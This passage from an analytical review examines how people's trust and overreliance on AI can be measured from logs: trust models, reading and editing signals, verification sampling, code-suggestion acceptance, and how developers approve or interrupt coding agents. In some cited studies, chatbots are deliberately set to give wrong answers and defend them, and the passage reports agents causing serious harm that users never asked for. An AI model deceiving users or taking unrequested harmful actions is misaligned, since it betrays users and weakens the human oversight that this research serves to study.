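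Input-output hidden Markov models are another family, in which outside events can affect both the transitions and the actions. Li and colleagues' model has this form, with tasks and feedback as the inputs. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, applied one to people supervising a simulated robot as it picked objects off grocery shelves. On each trial, the robot either asked for help or went ahead. If it went ahead, the supervisor could take over or let it continue. The robot succeeded 97% of the time on easy objects and 75% on hard ones, where obstacles blocked its path.

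The fitted model has a high-trust and a low-trust state. On easy objects, supervisors let the robot continue with a probability of 1.00 in the high state and 0.97 in the low state. On hard objects, the probabilities were 0.94 and 0.43. An analyst would therefore learn more about trust from a few difficult cases than from many routine ones. If the chance of high trust starts at 50% and the state stays fixed, ten easy trials without an intervention raise it to only about 58%, while one hard trial without an intervention raises it to about 69%.

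But the estimates for the low-trust state are rough, because supervisors were seldom in it. The 0.43 estimate has a standard error of 0.15, and one of the transition probabilities has a standard error of 0.56, so it is almost unknown. Under the model, a robot may be able to repair trust by asking for help with a hard object, but the estimated chance of recovery is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17. Estimates of complacency from a workplace log may have the same problem if episodes are rare.

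*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) keeps the two trust states and adds the robot's messages after a failed delivery as an input. The person chooses between sending the robot and delivering manually. A manual delivery produces no robot outcome, so once people stop using the robot, their decisions no longer provide evidence about how they respond to its performance.

Decision-process models also treat some of the inputs as choices that a machine can make to influence the person's state. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) built a model of this kind in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, but left the design of such choices to later work. Its four hidden states combine high or low trust in the automation with high or low confidence in one's own ability. In principle, this addresses a weakness of the simpler models, since people may accept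 help because they trust the helper or because they lack confidence in themselves.

Their 340 participants steered a penguin around obstacles in an online game. Before each of ten rounds, they chose whether to turn on an assistant, which in fact only made their mouse movements stronger or weaker. After each round, they rated their trust and self-confidence, and the researchers used the self-confidence ratings to fit the model. The model scored 0.72 at predicting whether people would turn the assistant on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler rule, which compared people's stated trust with their stated self-confidence, scored 0.58. But the model has 152 parameters, and Williams and colleagues warn that modest additions to its states or inputs would greatly increase the data it needs.

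| Model | Hidden state | Information needed besides the person's decisions | Obstacle for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One of three levels | Background, task features, whether each decision was right | Many errors never come to light |
| OPTIMo, as Xu describes it | A number from 0 to 1 | The AI's performance and regular trust reports | Each reviewer has to keep reporting trust |
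| Guo and Yang | A number from 0 to 1 | The AI's successes and failures and some trust reports | The estimate ignores the reviewer's decisions |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | High or low | Task difficulty, outcomes, requests for help | Few observations of the rarer state |
| Williams and colleagues | Trust and self-confidence, each high or low | Changes in performance and regular self-confidence ratings | Many parameters to estimate |

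Other recent work uses different models or collects more data. *A race to belief* (2025) studies students choosing between AI and human informants with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. Using response times as well as choices, an analyst can separately estimate whether someone leaned towards the AI from the start, how cautious they were, and how quickly the evidence moved them towards one option. This could in principle distinguish a reviewer who approves quickly out of habit from one who is quickly persuaded. Bruza (2025), in *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions*, uses the mathematics of quantum random walks to describe fluctuating trust judgments. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids much of the inference by recording people's first answers, their revised answers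 and a trust rating from 0 to 10 after every decision.

### Whether the hidden state is trust

A hidden Markov model produces numbered states, which researchers must name. Li and colleagues calculated the average probability of acceptance in each of their three states and labelled the states low, medium and high trust, from the lowest probability to the highest. People in the high-trust state therefore accept more often by definition.

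If the hidden states predict the next click, they capture something that persists from one decision to the next, but it may not be trust. Workers could produce the same run of acceptances because they wanted to finish quickly, found the profiles baffling or were convinced that the AI was accurate.

One of Li and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with calling the hidden state trust. People in the low state were 23 percentage points less likely to move up to the medium state after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice. If the state were trust, accepting correct advice should raise it more. People in the low state accept advice least often, so this figure may rest on few cases. Moves down from the other two states were more likely after wrong advice, as expected.

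Williams and colleagues also named their states after fitting the model. They used self-confidence ratings to identify the self-confidence states and the known link between trust and reliance to identify the trust states. When self-confidence was high, people turned on the assistant 89% of the time in one trust state and 10% in the other. When self-confidence was low, they turned it on 50% of the time in the state labelled high trust and 51% in the state labelled low trust, so these rates give no basis for deciding which label belongs to which state.

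The transitions between these low-confidence states are also odd. When a player in the state labelled low trust and low self-confidence got worse on both collisions and time, the model gave at least a 98% chance that trust would rise. Such players may have blamed themselves rather than the assistant, as Williams and colleagues suggest, but "trust" may instead be the wrong name for what distinguishes the two states. The model's trust estimates did predict participants' separate trust ratings better than chance, which gives the model some support beyond the behavioural data.

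Xu's drone study shows that trust can change without a detectable change in behaviour. Participants went through the same flight scenarios twice. Their trust ratings differed significantly the second time, but their rate of interventions did not. An analyst with only the intervention data would have had little reason to think that trust had changed.

Mangalindan and colleagues ask whether their hidden state can be called trust, and write that "most work does not directly justify this" when fitting models to behaviour. They compared the state with answers to a survey question about trust, and the two tended to rise together.

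For some purposes, it hardly matters whether the hidden state is called trust. Mangalindan and colleagues used their model to decide when the robot should ask for help with a hard object. The robot asked unless the estimated probability of high trust was above about 0.73. In a second experiment, with 18 people in the analysis, the median team score was 84 with this policy and 69 with one that ignored trust. Avoiding interruptions only requires a state that predicts them, but a manager who intends to tell a reviewer that they have become complacent needs to know what the state consists of.

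### From trust to complacency

Even if a hidden state is correctly labeled "trust", it doesn't measure complacency, because none of these models includes how much a person checks or how much checking the situation warrants. In the income task, accepting every recommendation gave the right answer 15 times out of 20. Participants who would have been right less than 75% of the time alone, and who couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong, did best by accepting them all. Their decisions would fit the high-trust state very well.

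The researchers also removed some of the people most relevant to complacency. Mangalindan and colleagues dropped six of the 39 participants recruited for the experiment behind their model, for behaviour such as constantly checking their phones or failing to follow basic instructions. Li and colleagues dropped workers who failed the attention check. These exclusions make sense in a study of trust, but they leave fewer examples of inattentive supervision for the models to fit.

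Late or missing feedback also makes such a model hard to use at work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not apply where people don't learn immediately how the AI performed, and their comparisons show that feedback was the more important input. The insurer learns of many mistakes late or never. If the analyst treats the absence of an appeal as a success, the model will count each undiscovered mistake as a correct acceptance and update its estimate of the reviewer's trust as though the AI had been right.

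## Signals from reading, editing and checking

The models of hidden trust leave out checking because their data contain little beyond what people decided, but many products record more. Suppose the insurer's software logs that a reviewer opened a claim, scrolled through the draft for 40 seconds, opened the repair estimate, changed one figure and approved. This log gives the manager some evidence of how the reviewer reached the decision. It could help separate reviewers whose approvals look identical, but each event has more than one explanation.

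### From raw events to an estimate

The software first records and timestamps raw events such as mouse movements, keypresses and clicks. A few minutes of work can produce thousands of events, and most mean nothing alone, so analysts merge them. For example, they combine a burst of small scroll events into one long scroll. They then cut the record into segments, either fixed lengths of time or units of work such as one claim.

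The next step is to describe each segment in numbers. An analyst can choose the features, such as seconds spent on the draft, characters changed and documents opened. Or a program can group similar segments into clusters without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for. Researchers then have to interpret and name the clusters, as they do with the states of a hidden Markov model.

The analysis so far does not address overreliance, so the analyst needs an independent measure of it, such as the number of planted errors each person left in their work. The analyst can then check whether people with a certain feature, or with many segments in a certain cluster, left more errors than others. A stricter test is to develop a rule for predicting errors from one group of people, then apply it unchanged to a different group.

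### Two readings of each signal

| Signal | Complacent reading | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Short dwell time (time between seeing an output and acting on it) | The person didn't read it | The case was simple, or the person already knew the file |
| Copying and pasting | The person moved the AI's text into their work unread | The person had read the text and saw no reason to retype it |
| Small edit distance (few changes to the AI's text) | The person didn't look for errors | The text needed few changes |
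| No sources opened | The person took the AI's claims on faith | The person knew the facts or checked them somewhere else |
| Follow-up questions to the AI | The person let the AI settle doubts about its own answer | The person was testing the answer or wanted to understand it |

Dwell time is most informative when it is extremely short. Most adults need over two minutes to read 600 words, so a reviewer who approves a 600-word draft after five seconds hasn't read all of it in that time. They may have seen an earlier version, though, or may have needed to check only one part, such as an amount at the top. Longer times are harder to interpret, since the reviewer may have had the draft open without reading it.

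Edit distance is usually the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It doesn't measure how much the changes matter. A reviewer who corrects a payment from £1,200 to £2,100 replaces only two characters, while another may rewrite three paragraphs in a friendlier tone and leave the wrong amount in place.

Similarity to the AI's text also has a baseline above zero. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to write two pieces about a short story, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. They compared every piece with the suggestion for its task, even if the writer had never seen it. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.676 for pieces written with the suggestion and 0.642 for those written without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overlap in vocabulary was 0.108 with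 the suggestion and 0.093 without it, a difference of borderline significance. Most of the resemblance therefore came from writing about the same story, much as a high acceptance rate can come from independent agreement.

Welzel and Vincent say they measured "adoption" and use "overreliance" only for cases where adoption does demonstrable harm. They checked the suggestions for mistakes beforehand and planted no errors in them.

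### Five patterns in chatbot logs

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered every step from raw events to a criterion in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, who used a GPT-4-based chatbot on their own computers. The study used three kinds of task, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt.

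In a survival quiz, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be to someone stranded on the moon or in a desert. They did one version with a chatbot and one without. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking and plausible reasons for it. Liu and colleagues scored each person's rankings against an expert ranking and measured overreliance by how much worse the person scored with the chatbot than without it.

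Participants also summarized a 700-word article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's material for the summary and 20 in its travel advice. For these tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the final answer. In all three tasks, the researchers instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors if anyone challenged them.

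On both the task page and the chatbot page, a browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, highlighting, deleting and pauses of more than three seconds. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 62 logs for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip.

They cut each log into overlapping segments that started one second apart, using six segment lengths from 10 to 60 seconds. They described each event with 37 numbers covering its type, time, page and details such as the length of pasted text. They then trained autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct it. These reduced each segment to 64 numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped segments with similar numbers.

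The result was 154 clusters. Each segment had the overreliance score of the person it came from. Liu and colleagues kept a cluster if its average score in a held-out test set was within 0.15 of its average in the training set and the difference was not statistically significant. They kept 54 clusters, 18 of which had scores significantly above or below those of the other segments. They examined the 20 most typical segments in each selected cluster, compared them with participants' accounts of their strategies, and described five patterns.

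| Pattern | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes followed by edits | 32 |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Not found | Scrolling and pausing on the task page near the start | 22 and 13 |
| Returning to the chatbot | Quiz | Switching back to its answer for each item | Scrolling through its answer, then ranking several items in a row | 25 |
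| Finding and editing text | Summary | Rapid scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Small edits at precise places | 34 |
| Pausing before a question | Quiz | A long pause on the task page, then typing and deleting on the chatbot page | Not found | 9 |

The participant counts come from a summary table in the paper. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some patterns, such as 36 instead of 32 for copying and pasting.

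The link between pasting and overreliance is partly mechanical. When a participant pastes a chatbot's paragraph that contains a planted error, the error enters their answer and counts toward their overreliance score unless they remove it. A participant who read the paragraph closely but missed the error would get the same score as one who didn't read it. The link is therefore better evidence of how errors get into people's work than of how carefully people check.

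The pause before a question is a more surprising signal, because questioning an answer sounds like the opposite of complacency. One question in this cluster was "But there is no air on the moon?" A participant with high overreliance recalled disagreeing with the chatbot until it "convinced me". Liu and colleagues suggest that these people sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. But the quiz didn't allow outside information, and the chatbot was instructed to defend its ranking. Someone who asks the same question of a chatbot that can admit a mistake may end up with a better answer, so in ordinary use this signal could indicate less overreliance.

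### Correlates, not tested predictors

The five patterns correlate with overreliance, but Liu and colleagues did not use them to predict which new people would leave errors in their work. They write that they have too little data to build a predictive model. Their test set doesn't show whether the patterns would predict overreliance in new people, because they used it to choose the clusters. They validated the autoencoders by leaving out one participant at a time, which tests only how well the networks compress a new person's behaviour.

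They also don't report standardized effect sizes or the share of people with high and low overreliance who showed each pattern. The insurer would need those shares to estimate how many careful reviewers a rule based on pasting would flag.

The significance tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. A 15-minute log yields almost 900 overlapping ten-second segments, all from one person and with the same score. Neighbouring segments share nine of their ten seconds, so they are far from independent. Even with independent data, testing 54 clusters at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three significant results by chance.

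The set-up may also have encouraged some of the behaviour. Liu and colleagues made the tasks hard enough that people would need the chatbot to finish in time. They told participants to use it and take the work seriously, and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't. They acknowledge that time pressure, motivation and expertise could produce the same patterns. Four of the five patterns appeared in only one task, so they may depend on the interface. The quiz, for instance, used a form, which gave people little reason to paste anything.

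Liu and colleagues suggest using the patterns to trigger help, such as highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes a long passage. This seems a reasonable use of weak evidence, since unnecessary highlighting would barely inconvenience a careful person. The evidence doesn't support telling someone they are complacent.

### Counting the steps that AI saves

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure reliance by how much work a person hands to AI, whether or not the AI makes mistakes. They estimate how many steps the person would have needed without AI and calculate the fraction saved:

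offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Here n is the number of steps in the observed workflow and m is the estimated number without AI. In one of the paper's examples, a developer accepts AI-written changes that make a web page work on small screens. This single step replaces nine in the simulated version without AI, including finding the relevant files, rewriting the layout rules and testing the page at several screen widths. If the developer's session has ten steps and only this one uses AI, then n is 10 and m is 18, the nine other steps plus the nine simulated ones. The score is 8 ÷ 18, or about 0.44.

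To obtain n, Padmakumar and colleagues record every keystroke and click with screenshots, which is much more intrusive than a log of approvals. Software splits the recording where the screen changes, and AI models describe each part and group the parts into steps. GPT-5.2 then identifies the steps that involved AI. For each one, it writes the steps an average person would have taken to get the same result without AI, in about as much detail as the surrounding steps. Replacing the AI-assisted steps with these gives m.

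Nobody observes how the person would have worked without AI, so the accuracy of the simulated workflow is hard to check. The researchers asked 20 participants to each rate five simulated replacements from their own sessions. Participants found over 60% of them reasonable and disagreed with about 15%. The simulated workflows also resembled recordings of people doing the same task more than recordings of people doing other tasks. These checks show that the steps are plausible, but the score depends on the number of steps. If the model had divided the same work into five steps instead of the nine above, the score would have been 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29.

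Because m refers to an average person, it doesn't account for differences in skill. An expert might fix the page in three steps, while a beginner might never manage it. Both get the same m for that step, although the AI saved the beginner far more work. Padmakumar and colleagues chose an average person because estimates of what a particular person would have done are noisy when there is little history to base them on.

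Forty experienced freelance developers took part in a test of the score. Each built one of four small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and the other half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on automated help under time pressure, so a valid score should be higher for the one-hour group.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
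| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of final code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental demand | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.40% | 9.68% | 0.03 |

The offloading score separated the groups as expected. Retained AI code differed in the same direction, but the difference was not significant, with a p-value not far above the usual threshold. With 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the offloading score is the better measure. The share of steps that involved AI also separated the groups without needing a simulated workflow, so it is unclear how much the simulation adds.

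### Why time pressure is only a partial test

A measure can correctly estimate the average difference between two groups and still misjudge many of the people in them. The correlation between the offloading score and the deadline was 0.37, so the deadline accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores. The rest could come from real differences in reliance, differences between the tasks or errors in the estimates, and the experiment can't separate them.

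Time pressure also affects the score by changing how much manual work a developer does. If the developer with a score of 0.44 has three more hours and spends them on ten more manual steps, both n and m rise by ten. The score falls to 8 ÷ 28, or 0.29, although the AI has done the same amount of work. The score falls by the same amount whether the developer spends those steps testing the AI's code or choosing colours.

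Padmakumar and colleagues also checked that the score falls when people use AI less. They replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the AI-assisted steps with their simulated equivalents, and the average score fell by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9%. But the formula practically guarantees a fall, because each replacement moves n closer to m. So the check shows that the calculation works as intended, but not that the score matches how much people rely on AI.

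A higher score under a short deadline doesn't show that anyone relied too much on AI. If someone has one hour to build an application, handing more of the work to AI may be the sensible choice. The researchers acknowledge that whether reliance is appropriate depends on what the person is trying to achieve.

### Developers who offloaded much and understood much

They chose understanding the finished code as an example of such a goal. After the task, each developer answered ten questions about how their application worked, such as how it stored data. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the code. If offloading reduces people's understanding, developers with high offloading scores should do worse.

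Across the whole group, the correlation between offloading scores and code understanding was weak, at −0.145. A cluster of 11 developers had moderate to high offloading scores but still understood their code well. Without them, the correlation was −0.440. Padmakumar and colleagues used the remaining developers to illustrate a threshold above which offloading counts as overreliance.

Five of the 11 reported using AI for features they didn't know how to build themselves. One said in an interview that they had planned back and forth with the AI because they didn't want to limit themselves to "one line of thinking". For people like this, a high score may reflect learning. The accounts from developers with high offloading and poor understanding were much closer to complacency. Four of the seven who gave reasons knew how to do the work but had used AI from habit or to save time. In interviews,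 some said they had been unaware of features in their own application, or had asked for a "typical" version of a feature and never checked what they got.

The cluster is a serious problem for any threshold based on the offloading score alone. The researchers identified it partly by its members' good understanding, so removing it was bound to strengthen the negative correlation among the others. An employer can't tell which group a new developer with a score of 0.60 belongs to without testing their understanding, and after that test the threshold adds little.

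### Recording what people open before they accept

A more direct way to measure checking is to identify the information a person would need to verify an output and record whether they open it before accepting the output. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced this method, called verification sampling, in 2008. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch used it in two later experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012).

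In the first, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Forty-two of them had an automated aid that offered a diagnosis, and the other 14 worked without the aid. Readings such as tank levels and gas flows stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The log therefore showed which readings each student had opened.

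The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings were necessary to confirm or rule out each diagnosis. Most faults required two to four, and the most complex also required the student to adjust the system and watch the result. The measure is:

verification score = necessary checks made before ordering the repair ÷ necessary checks

Unlike the other measures in this section, this one includes a standard of adequate checking, in the form of a list of necessary checks. But judging complacency also requires establishing that the risk justifies making those checks, which the list doesn't do. In the experiment, the researchers settled that question by telling students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis.

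While the aid was working correctly, students made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while their rate of necessary checks stayed about the same. They had mostly learned which readings they could skip, so a simple count of opened readings would have misleadingly shown a decline in checking. Students did cut corners when checking was laborious, completing 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex.

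When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students working without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Only 7 of the 18 had skipped a necessary check, while the other 11 had opened all the information they needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong.

The time students spent on each reading helps to explain this. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The two groups had spent about the same time per reading during the earlier, correct diagnoses, so dwell time in routine work did not predict who would miss the error. Those who caught it may also have slowed down because they had already noticed the contradiction, which gave them a reason to look longer.

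In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the students responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked them what they had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and five of these had opened all the necessary readings. Four of the five could not correctly report what the readings had shown, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Among the 77 who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked. The comparison isn't quite even, because a reading that exposes an error is easier to remember, but it supports the researchers' view that some people look without taking in what they see. An analyst can't detect this from a log of clicks, or even from eye tracking, which would show only where a person looked.

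People with high verification scores can therefore still miss an error, but a low score may still be a useful warning. According to Manzey and colleagues, most of the people who accepted wrong diagnoses in their group's earlier studies had not checked them fully. In the second experiment, students who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis also scored higher, making 97.4% of the necessary checks compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't. Two of the 44 students with this experience accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without it.

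Experiencing a failure may make people more careful only about that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience alarms that failed to sound during training, and told the others only that failures might occur. The experience made people check more for missed alarms, but it didn't make them check the aid's diagnoses more or accept fewer wrong ones. A reviewer could similarly check the amounts in drafts carefully but not whether the policy covers the claim, so the insurer would need a separate score for each.

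To use the method, the insurer would have to list the documents needed to verify each type of claim and keep them closed until the reviewer clicks on them. Putting a summary of the repair estimate beside the draft would save time, but the log would no longer show whether the reviewer had checked the estimate. For unusual claims, the insurer may not know in advance which documents are needed.

### Checking an AI's answers against a video

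*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a modern chatbot. In the study, 917 people answered questions about short videos on topics such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some had only the videos, and others could also ask an AI assistant with access to the videos. Each answer appeared in a known part of one video, and the log showed whether the person had played more than half of that part before responding. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third without warning.

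In that third round, people answered 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones without watching the relevant part. They got about 20% of these right. When they had watched it, they were less accurate than people without AI, by 9.4 percentage points for short videos and 5.1 for longer ones. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so it was of little use for detecting that the assistant had started to mislead people.

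Opening the source was a much better sign of protection here than in the spacecraft simulation, probably in part because the video stated the answer, while the students in the simulation had to combine several readings to work it out. Playing half of a passage also takes longer than clicking on a number.

Møller and colleagues didn't assign people to watch or skip the video, so those who watched may have been more careful in other ways. Some also watched because the assistant's answer seemed wrong. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video in 7.9% of responses when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With longer videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. Checking can thus be a response to a suspicious answer as well as a habit, so a log from a period when the AI makes few mistakes will contain less of it.

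When the assistant was helpful, people who skipped the relevant part of a short video were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those who watched it. For longer videos, the gap was 8.3 points. AI assistance also saved time, especially with longer videos. Whether skipping was complacent depends on how much the difference in accuracy mattered and how likely a deceptive answer was, and the viewing log contains neither.

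## What logs from deployed tools show: coding assistants, agents and clinical alerts

In the spacecraft and video experiments, the researchers knew which information people needed to open because they had designed the tasks. A company that logs its own product's use seldom knows this, but it can observe far more people doing work that matters to them. Many of the published logs come from programmers, who first used assistants that suggest code and now also use agents that carry out whole tasks. Doctors' responses to automatic warnings have been recorded for longer, and some researchers have checked patients' charts to judge those responses.

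### Acceptance rates for suggested code

In its early form, GitHub Copilot showed a suggestion whenever a programmer paused while typing. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, describe the resulting log, which recorded when each suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed the alternatives, along with some features of the suggestion and the surrounding code. Programmers could reject a suggestion just by typing something else.

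In *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, Ziegler and colleagues compared Copilot usage data with programmers' views of their own productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying Copilot in early 2022, and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data. Programmers accepted 27% of Copilot's suggestions. Acceptance rate correlated more strongly with perceived productivity than any other usage measure, but the correlation was only 0.24, which means it accounts for about 6% of the variation.

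The researchers also measured whether accepted code was still there, unchanged or nearly so, up to ten minutes later. They were surprised that this predicted perceived productivity less well than acceptance did. They attribute this to suggestions being useful as templates even when the programmer then rewrites them. A programmer with a high acceptance rate may therefore still edit heavily. None of the usage measures recorded whether the accepted code was correct, so the study supports using acceptance rates to monitor how useful the product is, but not how carefully people check its suggestions.

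Acceptance also varied with the time of week. Users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours, about 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends, although neither the model nor its prompts changed during the study. People may check less carefully in the evening, or they may be working on personal projects where the suggestions fit better and mistakes matter less, but the log doesn't show why they accepted more.

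Other companies have reported similar acceptance rates. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites 22% for Meta's assistant, and *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites about a third for Copilot at ZoomInfo. Programmers who reject most suggestions aren't necessarily reading them. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal, because rejections that fast were consistently blind in pilot studies.

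Changes to the product can also change the acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, published in October 2025, explains that focusing on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. Its new model raised that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. A programmer's acceptance rate might therefore rise after the update even if they checked every suggestion the same way as before.

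### Accepting first and checking later

Mozannar and colleagues studied what programmers were doing between the events in the log. They had 21 programmers complete coding tasks with Copilot, then watch recordings of their screens and label what they had been doing. The programmers labelled 3,137 segments, which included 1,096 suggestions.

One of the labels, "Deferring Thought For Later", was for accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it but planning to check it later. Programmers might do this because Copilot displayed suggestions in a single colour, and accepting one let them read it with the editor's normal highlighting. When Copilot offered one line at a time, they might also accept several lines before judging them together. Using the programmers' labels, Mozannar and colleagues estimated that dealing with the assistant took nearly twice as much time as existing metrics implied.

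The time between a suggestion appearing and the programmer's click can therefore be a poor measure of checking. A programmer who accepts ten lines in ten seconds and then studies them for two minutes would look careless to an analyst who measured only the time before the click. But a programmer who plans to check the code later may not do it, so the analyst also needs to know what happened after the click.

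Longer logs from the programmer's editor could supply some of this. *Evolving with AI* (2026) uses two years of logs provided by the software company JetBrains, from 400 devices whose users regularly used its AI assistant and 400 whose users never did. The logs record each time a programmer started debugging, which could be evidence of a later check, though the programmer may have been examining code that the AI didn't write. The regular users had all used the assistant every month from April to October 2024, so people who tried it and quickly gave up are in neither group.

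### Approving what an agent does

Depending on its settings, a coding agent asks for permission before some actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

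This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were acceptable. Plans also give people much more to disagree with than a single command does. A developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but has little reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap between the two rates could therefore be just as large even if people read both with equal care.

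The 97% approval rate also excludes actions that ran without a permission request. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that allows certain shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. The approval rate therefore includes few or no requests from people who have stopped checking commands altogether.

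Anthropic has better evidence for its claim from an experiment with seeded errors. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where an automated classifier reviews each action instead. These figures do measure outcomes, but users chose which mode to work in. Developers may prefer manual approval when they work on live databases, where mistakes are more serious, and this would make manual approval look worse than it is. Anthropic was also promoting its own product.

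Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Logs from then on will show people approving fewer actions, mostly because the software stopped prompting them for approval.

### Careful code review, quick approvals

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these developers, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a reliable difference. A researcher could therefore infer little from a log of approvals about how carefully someone reviews code, or the reverse.

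Approving code edits first and reviewing them later can be sensible, since the developer can still discard the changes. Doing the same with a command that deletes data or sends a password to another server is much riskier, because the harm may happen before the review and may leave no trace in the code. The share of developers who reported often approving actions without close review ranged from 21% for access to passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for internet access and connected tools.

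This ordering suggests that people take some account of risk, but developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. However, these are self-reports, and people who pay more attention to security may also be more willing to admit their lapses. The survey also didn't establish whether each case warranted a close review. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have no record to check their answers against.

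### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Developers can supervise an agent without approving every step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. A permission log mainly records decisions that developers make while the agent is working. A developer who restricts the agent to a copy of the project, lets it run freely and then reads every change may leave no approvals in the log.

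Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But people also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 5% of turns at around ten sessions and about 9% when they were much more experienced. (A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users may be letting the agent work and stepping in when needed, rather than giving up oversight.

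If that is right, an employer who treats fewer approvals as growing complacency will misjudge some of its most experienced staff. Wu and colleagues offer some support for this explanation, since 57% of their respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which is hard to explain if they simply stop paying attention.

But Anthropic reports automatic approval and interruptions as separate trends, which don't show whether the people who turned on automatic approval are the ones who interrupted more. Some experienced users may have stopped watching while others, who still approve each step, interrupted more often. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more intervention. The default settings also contribute to the rise in automatic approval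 with experience, because new users have to approve actions manually until they change them.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. According to Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. An increase in interruptions could therefore be partly due to impatience.

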